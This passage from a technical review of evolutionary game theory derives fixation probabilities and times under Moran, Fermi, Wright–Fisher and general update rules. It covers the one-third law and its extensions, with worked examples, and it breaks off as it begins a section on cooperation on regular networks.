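Because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, the product of the first k ratios is exp(−β × [Δ(1) + … + Δ(k)]). This is exact for every β, whereas replacing the product with a sum in the Moran process required w to be small.

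In a game between pairs, the payoff difference is a straight line, Δ(i) = ui + v. With average payoffs,

u = (R − S − T + P)/(N − 1) and v = [N(S − P) − R + P]/(N − 1).

The number u measures how much the cooperators' relative payoff changes with each additional cooperator. In a large population, v is close to S − P, the difference between what a cooperator and a defector earn against a defector. Adding up the first k differences gives uk(k + 1)/2 + vk, and the general formula for fixation becomes

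φ(j) = [E(0) + … + E(j − 1)]/[E(0) + … + E(N − 1)], with E(k) = exp(−β[uk(k + 1)/2 + vk]).

This is the exact probability that j cooperators take over, for any two-strategy game, any β and any N.

The sums have a simple closed form when u = 0, which means that switching strategy changes a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this property equal gains from switching, and the donation game has it. Both sums are then geometric series, and

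φ(j) = (1 − exp(−βvj))/(1 − exp(−βvN)).

This is Moran's formula for a mutant with constant relative fitness r = exp(βv). In the donation game v is −(c + b/(N − 1)), so a cooperator has the same fixation probability as a mutant with a constant fitness disadvantage.

When u is not zero, Traulsen and colleagues replaced the sums by integrals. The sum from k = 0 to j − 1 becomes an integral from −1/2 to j − 1/2, and completing the square in the exponent turns the integrand into a bell curve. The error function, erf(x) = (2/√π) × ∫ exp(−y²) dy with y running from 0 to x, measures the area under such a curve. The result is

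φ(j) ≈ [erf(ξ(j)) − erf(ξ(0))]/[erf(ξ(N)) − erf(ξ(0))], with ξ(j) = √(β/2u) × (uj + v).

If u is negative, the square root is imaginary, but the imaginary factors cancel and the probability is between 0 and 1.

This approximation's error shrinks as 1/N² and is already small in a population of 20. For a single tit-for-tat player among 19 defectors, with ten rounds per encounter and β = 0.1, the exact sum gives 0.1347 and the error-function formula gives 0.1344. The formula also requires less computation, and Traulsen and colleagues note that evaluating the original sums of products numerically is prone to error.

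### The weak-selection limit

For small β, γ(i) = exp(−βΔ(i)) is approximately 1 − βΔ(i). The Moran process gives the same expression with w in place of β, so the rest of the earlier derivation carries over. For j initial cooperators the result is

φ(j) ≈ j/N + β × [j(N − j)/6N] × [(N + j)u + 3v].

A single cooperator is therefore favoured over neutrality if (N + 1)u + 3v > 0. Substituting u and v and multiplying by N − 1 gives

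R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4),

which is the condition that Nowak and colleagues derived for the Moran process. The match holds at every population size, so the one-third law for large populations also applies to the Fermi process. Other smooth copying rules have the same limit up to a rescaling of β, as *Universality of weak selection* (2010) shows.

The two processes agree because fixation depends only on the ratio γ. Their individual steps differ even when selection is weak. To first order, with the common factor i(N − i)/N² left out, the probabilities of a rise and a fall are

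| | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi process | 1/2 + βΔ(i)/4 | 1/2 − βΔ(i)/4 |
| Moran process | 1 + wΔ(i)(N − i)/N | 1 − wΔ(i)i/N |

To first order, the probability that the number of cooperators falls, divided by the probability that it rises, is 1 − βΔ(i) in the Fermi process and 1 − wΔ(i) in the Moran process. The two processes differ from the terms in β² and w² onward. In the earlier three-player donation game, at an intensity of 0.1, the first-order fixation probability of a lone cooperator is 0.2667. The exact probability is slightly lower in the Moran process and slightly higher, 0.2693, in the Fermi process.

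### A Prisoner's Dilemma with twenty players

Traulsen and colleagues tested their formulas on a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 in a population of 20. They used accumulated payoffs, meaning that each player's payoff is the total from its 19 encounters. With i cooperators,

π_C = 3(i − 1) + (20 − i) = 17 + 2i

π_D = 4i + 2(19 − i) = 38 + 2i

A cooperator always earns 21 less than a defector, so u = 0 and v = −21. The probability that a single cooperator takes over is

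ρ_C = (exp(21β) − 1)/(exp(420β) − 1),

while the first-order formula reduces to 0.05 − 9.975β.

| β | N × β × 21 | Exact probability | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 0.0036 | −0.0498 |
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.0407 | 0.0400 |
| 0.0001 | 0.042 | 0.04901 | 0.04900 |

A single cooperator in a population of 20 takes over with probability 0.05 under neutral drift. At β = 0.01 the probability is about one fourteenth of that, and the first-order formula gives a negative value. Traulsen and colleagues describe β = 0.01 as very weak selection, and it is the only intensity in their comparison at which cooperators have a reasonable chance of taking over in this game. That chance depends on starting with many cooperators. Ten out of 20 take over with probability 0.11, and 19 out of 20 with probability 0.81.

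The approximation fails because an exponential is close to a straight line only when its exponent is small. The exponent in the denominator, 420β, is N × β × the payoff difference, so it can be large even when β is small.

The same product measures the strength of selection relative to drift. In a large population with a fraction x of cooperators, N steps of the process change x by x(1 − x) × tanh(βΔ/2) on average, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For small β this is approximately x(1 − x)βΔ/2, which is β/2 times the rate given by the replicator equation. Over the same time, chance adds a variance of x(1 − x)/N, which does not depend on the game. The ratio of the average change to the variance is then approximately NβΔ/2. When this ratio is small, drift dominates and payoffs make only a small correction.

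Some papers use accumulated payoffs and others use average payoffs, so the same β can represent different strengths of selection. With average payoffs, the cooperator's disadvantage is 21/19, or about 1.1, instead of 21. At β = 0.01, its probability of taking over is 0.045, more than twelve times the value with accumulated payoffs. To convert from accumulated to average payoffs without changing the process, one multiplies β by N − 1, the number of encounters. For a fixed game in a large population, the weak-selection formula therefore requires β to be small compared with 1/N for average payoffs and with 1/N² for accumulated payoffs.

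Traulsen and Hauert mix the two conventions. They define average payoffs, but their error-function formula has an extra factor of N − 1 under the square root, which belongs to accumulated payoffs. The choice of convention does not affect the weak-selection conditions, because dividing all payoff differences by N − 1 leaves their signs unchanged.

### Which strategy does better at any intensity

The ratio of the two fixation probabilities, ρ_D/ρ_C, is the product of all N − 1 values of γ. In the Fermi process with average payoffs, turning the product into a sum gives

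ρ_C/ρ_D = exp((β/2) × [R(N − 2) + SN − TN − P(N − 2)]).

Cooperation is therefore favoured over defection if

R(N − 2) + SN > TN + P(N − 2).

This condition, given earlier for the Moran process under weak selection, holds in the Fermi process for every β above zero. Stronger selection moves the ratio of the two probabilities further from 1 but never changes which one is larger.

The standard Moran process does not have this property, as a game with R = 13, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 shows in a population of three. A single player of the first strategy earns 1 while the other two earn 3 each. When two players use it, they earn 7 each and the third earns 4. The payoff differences are −2 and +3, which add up to 1, so in the Fermi process the first strategy is favoured over the second at every β. In the Moran process, the ratio of its fixation probability to that of the second strategy is

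[1/(1 + 2w)] × [(1 + 6w)/(1 + 3w)].

This is above 1 only when w is below 1/6. At w = 1 it is 7/12, so the second strategy is more likely to take over. The reversal happens because fitness ratios, unlike payoff differences, depend on the level of payoffs. Earning 1 when others earn 3 is a threefold disadvantage, and earning 7 when the other player earns 4 does not make up for it.

Being favoured over neutrality can depend on β even in the Fermi process. Traulsen and colleagues studied a coexistence game known as the snowdrift game. With R = 3, S = 2, T = 4, P = 1, accumulated payoffs and 20 players, their sum gives the following probabilities:

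| β | One cooperator takes over | One defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 7.6% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 84% |

At both positive intensities, a defector is more likely than a cooperator to take over, as the condition requires. But a cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer at β = 0.05 and less likely at β = 0.1. Cooperators have an advantage while there are fewer than nine of them, so they establish themselves easily. To take over, they must then spread against selection, which becomes much harder as β grows. Traulsen and colleagues found that the starting number also matters little at these intensities. When cooperators initially make up anywhere between about 25 and 75 percent of the population, their probability of taking over is roughly 15 percent at β = 0.05 and 2 percent at β = 0.1.

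### The extension to any mutation rate

Unless mutations are rare, fixation probabilities don't show which strategy is more common. To prove that the same condition holds at any mutation rate, Antal and colleagues used a version of the Fermi process in which the chosen individual copies a role model as before with probability 1 − μ and adopts one of the two strategies at random with probability μ.

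Their proof starts from the case in which the two sides of the condition are equal. Because the payoff difference Δ(i) is linear in i, the sum Δ(i) + Δ(N − i) is the same for every i, and in this case it is zero. This means that i cooperators have the same advantage over the rest of the population as i defectors would. The number of cooperators is then as likely to rise from i as to fall from N − i, so swapping the names of the strategies leaves the process unchanged, and each strategy makes up half the population on average in the long run. Raising R or S makes increases in cooperation more likely and decreases less likely, while raising T or P has the opposite effect. Cooperators are therefore more common than defectors whenever the left-hand side of the condition is larger.

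When mutation is very frequent, random changes keep the population near an even split, so selection favors the strategy that earns more there. The payoff difference at i = N/2 has the same sign as the sum of all the differences, so the condition is the same as for rare mutations.

The proof requires that payoffs add up over pairwise encounters, that the update rule depends only on payoff differences and otherwise treats the strategies alike, and that mutation is equally likely in both directions. The Moran process satisfies the update-rule condition under weak selection, or at any selection intensity if fitness is exp(w × payoff). With this exponential fitness, γ(i) is exp(−wΔ(i)), and all fixation probabilities are the same as in the Fermi process with β = w.

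In games with more than two players, Δ(i) can be curved, and the symmetry argument no longer works. Wu and colleagues found that the more common strategy in such games can change as selection strengthens, even when mutations are rare, and that whether it does depends on the copying function. With the Fermi function, this reversal doesn't occur when mutations are rare, because ρ_C/ρ_D is still the exponential of β times the sum of the Δ(i).

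The results also assume that all players face the same payoffs. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) studied populations whose members differ, for example in how much they can contribute to a common project. They proved that when defectors outperform cooperators, both Moran and Fermi updating put an upper limit on how often players cooperate. Under either rule, a player may adopt a strategy that works well for someone else but not for itself.

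Even where the condition holds, a population may take a very long time to show which strategy is more common. Antal and colleagues point out that in coordination games under strong selection, both fixation probabilities are very small. In the 20-player game with R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, accumulated payoffs and β = 0.1, a single defector takes over about once in 7,700 attempts, and a single cooperator about three times in a million.

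### How long a takeover takes

The Moran and Fermi processes have the same fixation probabilities to first order, but they take different amounts of time. In *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, Altrock and Traulsen (2008) calculated two average times for a single newcomer. The unconditional time is the average time until the newcomer's strategy either takes over or dies out. The conditional time is the average over only the cases in which it takes over.

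The calculation begins like the one for fixation probabilities. If t(i) is the expected number of remaining steps from state i, then

t(i) = 1 + T⁻(i)t(i − 1) + [1 − T⁺(i) − T⁻(i)]t(i) + T⁺(i)t(i + 1),

because one step passes and the process then continues from wherever it has arrived. The 1 at the start makes the difference. When the equation is rearranged and divided by T⁺(i), it leaves a term 1/T⁺(i), so the times depend on the transition probabilities themselves as well as on their ratio.

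Writing H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), and using average payoffs, the first-order results are

| | Fermi process | Moran process |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional time | 2NH + βvN(N − 1 − H) | NH + wv[N(N + 1 − 2H)/2 − 1] |
| Conditional time | 2N(N − 1) × [1 − βu(N + 3)(N − 2)/36] | N(N − 1) × [1 − wuN(N − 2)/36] |

With 20 individuals and no selection, the population becomes uniform after about 142 steps in the Fermi process and 71 in the Moran process. A successful takeover takes 760 and 380 steps respectively. The Fermi process takes twice as long because, without selection, a player who meets a different strategy copies it only half the time, whereas a Moran offspring always replaces somebody. Some versions of pairwise comparison let either member of the pair copy the other, which halves the times.

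Even after this rescaling, the effect of selection on the conditional time, relative to the neutral value, is (N + 3)/N times as large in the Fermi process at equal intensity. The effect is 15 percent larger with 20 individuals, but the difference disappears as N grows.

In both processes the unconditional time depends on the game only through v, and the conditional time only through u. The unconditional time averages over all attempts, and most new strategies die out while still rare, so it mainly reflects how a newcomer does among residents. The conditional time covers only strategies that take over. These pass through every frequency, so all four payoffs affect their speed. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) extends these calculations to a wider range of functions linking payoffs to fitness or copying.

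Since u = 0 in the donation game, weak selection makes a cooperative takeover less likely but, to first order, does not change how long a successful one takes. In a coordination game u is positive, so successful takeovers are faster than under neutral drift even when selection makes them rarer. A strategy that always earns more than its rival can take longer to spread than a neutral one if its advantage shrinks as it becomes common, which makes u negative. Altrock and Traulsen found that this slowdown occurs only under weak selection, since sufficiently strong selection speeds up the takeover again.

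Selection affects fixation time most in coexistence games. Traulsen and colleagues considered a snowdrift game with R = 0.75, S = 0.5, T = 1 and P = 0, accumulated payoffs and 20 players. At β = 1, a single cooperator is almost certain to take over eventually, but this takes on the order of a billion steps on average because selection keeps returning the population to a mixture of the two strategies.

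In simulations with 20 players at β = 0.05, Traulsen and colleagues measured how long a single defector needed to take over a population of cooperators. The times clustered around their average in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the snowdrift game they varied so widely that the average had little predictive value.

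## 2005–2015: which update processes share the weak-selection limit

The Moran and Fermi processes change one individual at a time. Sewall Wright's earlier model, now usually called the Wright–Fisher process, replaces the whole population at once, as in annual plants. Each of the N members of a new generation draws a parent from the old one, with probability proportional to fitness. The number of cooperators can jump from any value to any other, so the fixation formula based on the ratios γ(i) does not apply.

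Sabin Lessard in 2005, and Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak in 2006, found that the one-third law holds for this process too. In 2007 Lessard and Véronique Ladret extended the law to a large class of processes that includes both models. *On selection in finite populations* (2018) describes their work as an exception in the literature on evolutionary stability, which had relied almost entirely on the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes.

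### Deriving the law from ancestry

Lessard (2011), in *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution*, gives a version of the argument that does not require the population to change in single steps. Let x(t) be the frequency of newcomers t steps after the first one arrives. This frequency ends at 1 with probability ρ and otherwise at 0, so ρ is its average final value. It is also the starting frequency plus all the average changes along the way:

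ρ = 1/N + Σ E[x(t + 1) − x(t)], with t running from 0 upwards.

Under weak selection, the average change from a frequency x is proportional to wx(1 − x)Δ(x). In a large population, Δ(x) = (R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x). Each change already contains the factor w, so to first order we can average over x(t) as if payoffs had no effect. Selection then favours the newcomer over neutrality if

(R − T) × Σ E[x²(1 − x)] + (S − P) × Σ E[x(1 − x)²] > 0.

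x²(1 − x) is the probability that, of three individuals drawn at random, the first two are newcomers and the third is a resident. Without mutation, every newcomer descends from the original one, so we can find both sums by tracing the ancestry of three individuals.

Suppose lineages merge only two at a time, with each pair equally likely to merge. Let one unit of time be the average time two lineages take to merge. Three lineages contain three pairs, so the first merger takes a third of a unit on average. The two remaining lineages then take one more unit, on average, to merge.

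The first two individuals can be newcomers and the third a resident only if the first two already share an ancestor that the third does not. The first merger joins this pair with probability 1/3, and the third lineage then stays separate for one unit on average, so the total is 1/3. The first individual alone can be a newcomer only if its lineage is separate from the other two. This holds for a third of a unit on average while all three are separate, and for one more unit on average if the first merger joins the other two, which has probability 1/3. The total is 2/3.

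In both cases, the ancestor in question is the original newcomer with probability 1/N, so this factor cancels. The two sums are in the ratio 1 to 2, and the condition is

(R − T) + 2(S − P) > 0,

which is the one-third law.

### Kingman's condition

The mathematician John Kingman described this pattern of pairwise mergers in 1982, and geneticists call it the Kingman coalescent. Let p₂ be the probability, without selection, that two random individuals have the same parent one step earlier, and let p₃ be the probability for three. For a process to have this kind of ancestry, p₂ must approach zero as the population grows, and p₃ must become negligible compared with p₂. This means that families that make up a sizeable share of the population must be too rare to matter.

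In the Wright–Fisher process, p₂ is 1/N and p₃ is 1/N², so the ratio p₃/p₂ is 1/N. In the Moran process, only one individual is born at each step, so three individuals can never share a parent one step earlier. Both processes therefore meet the condition.

Lessard also assumes that all individuals have the same prospects when payoffs have no effect, and that a strategy's expected number of offspring rises linearly with its fitness. The other details of reproduction can vary freely. For example, a random fraction of the population may die at each step, and the survivors' family sizes may depend on one another.

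These details do affect how strongly selection acts. In a large population, Lessard's general formula gives

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/6)(R + 2S − T − 2P) for the Moran process, and

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/3)(R + 2S − T − 2P) for the Wright–Fisher process.

Selection has twice the effect in the Wright–Fisher process as in the Moran process because drift is half as strong. Over N births, payoffs shift the average frequency equally in both processes, but chance adds twice as much variance in the Moran process. Selection changes a mutant's fixation probability in the same direction in both, so they favour the same mutants.

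### Very uneven family sizes

Lessard showed in 2007 that cooperation is less likely to evolve if a few individuals leave a very large share of the offspring. The reason can be seen from the calculation with three lineages. Suppose that at each step one individual, chosen in proportion to fitness, has enough offspring to replace a fraction q of the population. Two random individuals both belong to this family with probability p₂ = q², and three with probability p₃ = q³. The ratio p₃/p₂ is therefore q, which does not shrink as the population grows.

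Three lineages can now merge all at once. This shortens the time during which two individuals descend from the newcomer while a third does not. The two sums are in the ratio (1 − q) to (2 − q) instead of 1 to 2, and selection favours a newcomer in a coordination game only if

x* < (1 − q)/(3 − 2q).

For tit-for-tat against always-defect, with the payoffs used by Nowak and colleagues, the barrier x* is 1/(2n − 3), where n is the average number of rounds. The condition then gives these thresholds:

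| Share of the population replaced by one family | Barrier must be below | Rounds needed by tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.333 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.321 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 7.5 |

Tit-for-tat has an advantage when its players meet each other while there are still defectors to outcompete. If one family can replace 90 percent of the population, a strategy tends to go from rare to nearly universal in a single step, so it spends little time at the frequencies where reciprocity gives an advantage.

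Lessard considers such extreme skew unlikely in most real situations. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) notes that the variance in offspring number can be far greater in nature than classical models assume. But a large variance does not break Kingman's condition if even the largest families are a tiny part of the population. The 2022 paper also found an opposite effect, in which large variance can favour cooperators in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even though defectors always have higher expected fitness. Its model lies outside Lessard's assumptions because population size varies and the variance in offspring number may depend on the mean. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* also suggests that there may be no analogue of the one-third law when population size fluctuates.

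### Games with more than two players

Many cooperative projects involve groups. Shun Kurokawa and Yasuo Ihara in 2009, and Chaitanya Gokhale and Arne Traulsen in 2010, extended the law to games in which m randomly chosen individuals interact at once. Let A(k) be the payoff to a newcomer whose m − 1 co-players include k other newcomers, and let B(k) be the payoff to a resident with the same co-players. In a large population, weak selection favours a single newcomer over neutrality if

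Σ (m − k)[A(k) − B(k)] > 0, with k running from 0 to m − 1.

The weights follow from the rule ∫ (1 − x)Δ(x) dx > 0 that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived for arbitrary payoffs. A player has exactly k newcomers among the m − 1 others with probability

[(m − 1)!/(k!(m − 1 − k)!)] × x^k × (1 − x)^(m − 1 − k).

Multiplying this by 1 − x and integrating gives (m − k)/[m(m + 1)]. The denominator is the same for every k, so the relative weights are m − k. With two players, the weights are 2 for S − P and 1 for R − T, which gives the one-third law.

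Kurokawa and Ihara obtained this result for the Moran process, as did Gokhale and Traulsen. Lessard proved it in 2011 for every process that meets Kingman's condition, after Traulsen raised the question at a workshop. Instead of three lineages, the proof follows m + 1, which belong to a player, its m − 1 co-players and one competitor.

In the simplest public goods game, each cooperator contributes 1, and the group multiplies the total by some factor and shares it equally among its m members. A cooperator gets back only the factor divided by m from its own contribution, so A(k) − B(k) is the same for every k and is positive only if the factor exceeds m. As in the one-shot donation game, weak selection therefore favours cooperation only when contributing raises the contributor's own payoff.

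Other projects succeed only if enough people contribute. Suppose that contributing costs 1, and that a successful project is worth V to every member of a group of five, including those who did not contribute. A contribution changes the outcome only when it is the last one needed. The other cases count against cooperators, and the weights add up to 15. The condition gives the following minimum values of V:

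| Contributors needed, out of five | V must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 15 |

The required value rises because the decisive situation occurs later in an invasion, when it has less weight. If cooperation is compared with defection instead of neutrality, every k has the same weight, and V must exceed 5 no matter how many contributors the project needs.

Games with several players have no universal counterpart to the one-third threshold. When all five players must contribute, Δ(x) = Vx⁴ − 1, which crosses zero once. At V = 15 the crossing is at x = 0.51, so selection can favour a single cooperator even if cooperators do worse than defectors until they make up half the population. The advantage of cooperating is then small over a wide range of frequencies and rises steeply when nearly everyone cooperates. In other games Δ(x) crosses zero several times,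 so there is no single barrier.

Researchers continue to use such expansions. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* applies one to populations divided into communities.

### Any imitation or fitness function

Kingman's condition concerns who leaves offspring. *Universality of weak selection* answers the separate question of whether the result depends on the function that turns payoffs into copying or reproduction in pairwise comparison and Moran processes.

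In pairwise comparison, let the probability of copying be g(β × payoff difference), where g is any function that does not fall as the role model's advantage rises. The number of cooperators rises with a probability proportional to g(βΔ(i)) and falls with a probability proportional to g(−βΔ(i)). For small β,

γ(i) = g(−βΔ(i))/g(βΔ(i)) ≈ 1 − [2g′(0)/g(0)] × βΔ(i).

For the Fermi function, g(0) is 1/2 and the slope g′(0) is 1/4, so the factor in square brackets is 1. Any other function multiplies β by a constant, and the fixation probability of a single newcomer becomes

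ρ ≈ 1/N + β × [2g′(0)/g(0)] × (N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]/(6N),

with u and v defined by Δ(i) = ui + v as before. If the constant is positive, it cannot change the sign of the correction, so the one-third law holds.

The Moran process works in the same way. If fitness is f(w × payoff), where f is an increasing function with f(0) = 1, then

γ(i) = f(wπ_D(i))/f(wπ_C(i)) ≈ 1 − f′(0) × wΔ(i).

Under weak selection, the slope f′(0) of the fitness function rescales w. Linear fitness, 1 + w × payoff, and exponential fitness, exp(w × payoff), both have a slope of 1, so they agree to first order without rescaling.

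The factor 2g′(0)/g(0) depends on both the slope g′(0) and the probability g(0) that a player copies an equally successful one. György Szabó and Christoph Hauert used the function 1/(1 + exp(α − x)), in which a positive α makes players reluctant to switch. Raising α from 0 to 2 lowers g(0) from 50 to 12 percent but raises the factor from 1 to 1.76. Reluctance slows the process but makes the direction of change more sensitive to payoffs, because a given payoff difference has a larger proportional effect on a small probability.

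The result requires g(0) to be positive, but g(0) is zero if people copy only those who earn more. A takeover is then either certain or impossible, no matter how small β is, so the process has no weak-selection limit.

### Functions that break the law

The slope at zero must also be positive. *Universality of weak selection* gives the example

g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x³)).

This function rises from 0 to 1 like the Fermi function and also equals 1/2 at zero, but it is flat there. Such a rule would suit people who hardly notice small payoff differences but respond to large ones. The ratio γ(i) is exp(−β³Δ(i)³), so the terms in β and β² vanish. The first effect of the game is

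ρ ≈ 1/N + (β³/N²) × Σ (N − i)Δ(i)³.

In a large population, selection therefore favours the newcomer if ∫ (1 − x)Δ(x)³ dx > 0. In a coordination game Δ(x) is a positive constant times x − x*, and working out the integral gives

1 − 5x* + 10x*² − 10x*³ > 0.

This holds for barriers below about 0.377. Take a coordination game with R = 16, P = 9 and S = T = 0, whose barrier is 0.36. Under the one-third law, selection disfavours the first strategy, because R + 2S = 16 is less than T + 2P = 18. With the cubic function, selection favours it, because cubing gives more weight to large payoff differences, and the largest difference in this game is the first strategy's advantage when it is common.

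In the Moran process, the fitness function 1 + x³ also breaks the one-third law. The leading effect of selection depends on π_C³ − π_D³, which changes when the same amount is added to every payoff. In coordination games with S = T = 0, the barrier must be below 0.386. Adding a large constant to all four payoffs moves this threshold towards one third, even though payoff differences stay the same, so no fixed number can replace one third.

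*Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* allows functions with a negative slope, for which a higher payoff lowers fitness or makes imitation less likely. The factor multiplying the intensity of selection is then negative, which reverses the law's inequality.

### Agreement to second order

Two pairwise comparison processes that agree to first order in β also agree to second order. The logarithm of γ(i) is ln g(−βΔ(i)) − ln g(βΔ(i)), which changes sign when Δ(i) does, so its expansion has no squared term. Up to β², γ(i) is therefore the same as in a Fermi process with a rescaled β, and differences begin at β³.

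The Moran process lacks this symmetry, because f takes each payoff separately. To second order,

ln γ(i) ≈ −wf′(0)Δ(i) + (w²/2) × [f′(0)² − f″(0)] × [π_C(i)² − π_D(i)²].

The last bracket depends on the level of payoffs as well as their difference. The term remains with linear fitness, where f″(0) = 0, but disappears with exponential fitness, where f″(0) = f′(0)².

The earlier donation game with three players, b = 2 and c = 1 shows the effect. With fitness 1 + w × payoff and w = 0.1, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.271. If everyone also receives 10 regardless of strategy, the probability rises to 0.301, because the same payoff difference is now a smaller part of total fitness. In the Fermi process the probability is 0.269 with or without the extra 10. The first-order formula gives 0.267 in every case.

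Pairwise comparison processes agree on the duration of a takeover only to first order. Without selection, a successful takeover by a single newcomer lasts N(N − 1)/g(0) steps on average. To first order, the game changes this time by the same proportion for every g once β is rescaled. As in the Fermi process, this change depends only on u. A single cooperator who takes over needs as long on average as a single defector who does, so swapping the strategies' names must leave the time unchanged, and the swap changes v but not u. At second order, the curvature g″(0) also matters, and adjusting β generally cannot compensate for it.

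### The only pair that always agrees

The Fermi process and the Moran process with exponential fitness have the same fixation probabilities at every intensity of selection. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, looked for other pairs of processes that agree for every two-strategy game and every intensity, and found none apart from rescaling. They assumed that g(x) + g(−x) = 1, meaning that when two players compare payoffs, the probabilities that each would copy the other add up to 1.

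The proof begins with a game in which each strategy earns a constant payoff, whatever the others do. The ratio γ is then the same in every state, and the fixation probability is

ρ = 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N − 1)).

This falls steadily as γ rises, so two processes with the same ρ must have the same γ. Let x be one strategy's payoff and y the other's, each multiplied by the intensity of selection. The two ratios agree for all payoffs only if

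f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x).

The right-hand side depends only on the difference x − y, so the left-hand side must too. Adding a fixed amount to a payoff must therefore always multiply fitness by the same factor, and only an exponential function does this. Linear fitness 1 + x fails because raising the payoff from 0 to 1 doubles fitness, while raising it from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 1.5.

Hence f(x) = f(0) × exp(λx) for some positive constant λ. Setting y = 0 gives g(x)/g(−x) = exp(λx), and together with g(x) + g(−x) = 1 this leaves only

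g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−λx)).

This is the Fermi function, with λ absorbed into the intensity of selection. The constant f(0) has no effect because only fitness ratios matter. Conversely, when f and g satisfy the equation, γ(i) is the same in every state of every game, so the fixation probabilities agree.

Without the assumption g(x) + g(−x) = 1, other copying functions are possible. If people make only half of the changes they would make in the Fermi process, takeovers last twice as long but remain equally likely. In general, one can multiply the Fermi function by any function that has the same value at x and −x, provided that the product is still a probability that increases with x. Fitness must be exponential in all of these cases.

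In a wider class of imitation rules, the copying probability depends on both payoffs separately. Wu and colleagues showed that every increasing, positive fitness function has a matching rule in this class, in which the probability of copying is the role model's fitness divided by the sum of the two players' fitnesses. With exponential fitness, this probability is again the Fermi function.

A coexistence game with R = 1, S = 5, T = 6 and P = 0 shows how far apart two common choices can be. In a population of three, a single player of the first strategy takes over with these probabilities:

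| Intensity of selection | Fermi process, or Moran process with exponential fitness | Moran process with fitness 1 + w × payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.353 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.356 |

At an intensity of 0.1, the choice of process hardly matters. As selection strengthens, the newcomer's fixation probability falls towards zero in the Fermi process but rises towards 0.357 in the Moran process with linear fitness. In this game, a lone newcomer has an advantage over the residents, but two newcomers are at a disadvantage. Under strong selection in the Fermi process, newcomers almost never increase from two to three. With linear fitness, the residents' advantage over two newcomers never exceeds a factor of two.

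Wu and colleagues conclude that modellers should not treat the two kinds of process as interchangeable outside weak selection. They also interpret exponential fitness biologically, with payoff as a growth rate that the exponential function converts into a number of offspring. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* likewise shows that, beyond weak selection, only one function from payoff to fecundity satisfies some natural qualitative assumptions.

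### Three strategies

With three strategies, the choice of update process can affect how cooperation rises and falls over time, as well as the chance that one strategy takes over. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, studied unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-tat players had to remember the other player's last move, which slightly lowered their payoff, and mutation kept all three strategies present.

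In an infinite population, for suitable mutation rates and costs, the frequencies of defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators spiral in towards a stable mixture. In a finite population, chance keeps pushing the frequencies away from this mixture, so they keep cycling. Tit-for-tat players replace defectors, unconditional cooperators then spread, and defectors exploit them. The size of these cycles shrinks only as 1/√N, and they can still be substantial in a population of 10,000.

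Bladon and colleagues compared four update rules at the same mutation rate and memory cost. The cycles were faster and larger in the Fermi process than in the Moran process. For any given cost, the infinite-population version of the Fermi process is closer to the point where the mixture becomes unstable, so disturbances die away more slowly. The Fermi process also tended to produce faster and larger cycles in a four-strategy version where players sometimes make mistakes.

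These calculations used w = 1, so they do not contradict the agreement between the two processes under weak selection. They also describe fluctuations under continuing mutation, which the fixation probability of a single newcomer does not measure.

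## 2006–2009: cooperation on regular networks and the effect of the update rule

In a well-mixed population, weak selection never favours cooperation in the one-shot donation game under any of the usual update rules. On a network, it can favour cooperation under some update rules but not others. If individuals play and compete only with a few neighbours, offspring end up next to their parents, and imitators next to those they copied. Cooperators then tend to have other cooperators around them, so they receive more help than defectors do. But they also compete with each other, and a cooperator who reproduces more because of a neighbour's help may only replace another cooperator. The balance between these effects depends on the update rule.

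On a regular network everyone has the same number of neighbours, k. This number is 2 on a ring, 4 on a square lattice and N − 1 on the complete network, which corresponds to a well-mixed population. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. An individual with j cooperating neighbours therefore earns a total of bj − ck if it cooperates and bj if it defects. Fitness is again 1 − w + w × payoff.

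Four update rules are common:

| Rule | What happens in one step |
|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place in proportion to fitness. |
| Birth-death | One individual reproduces, with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. |
| Imitation | A random individual keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to the fitness of all k + 1 individuals. |
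| Pairwise comparison | A random individual compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and may copy that neighbour, for example with the Fermi probability. |

Nowak and colleagues note that the death-birth rule can also describe social learning, in which a random individual decides to change its strategy and adopts one of its neighbours' strategies with probability proportional to their success. The individual's own success has no effect on this choice, whereas it does under the imitation rule.

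### Working out a ring by hand

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, began with the ring, where the calculation is exact. All cooperators descended from a single one form an unbroken row, so the population can change only at the two ends of the row. Near an end, the payoffs are

| Second defector | Defector at the boundary | Cooperator at the boundary | Second cooperator |
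|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | b − 2c | 2b − 2c |

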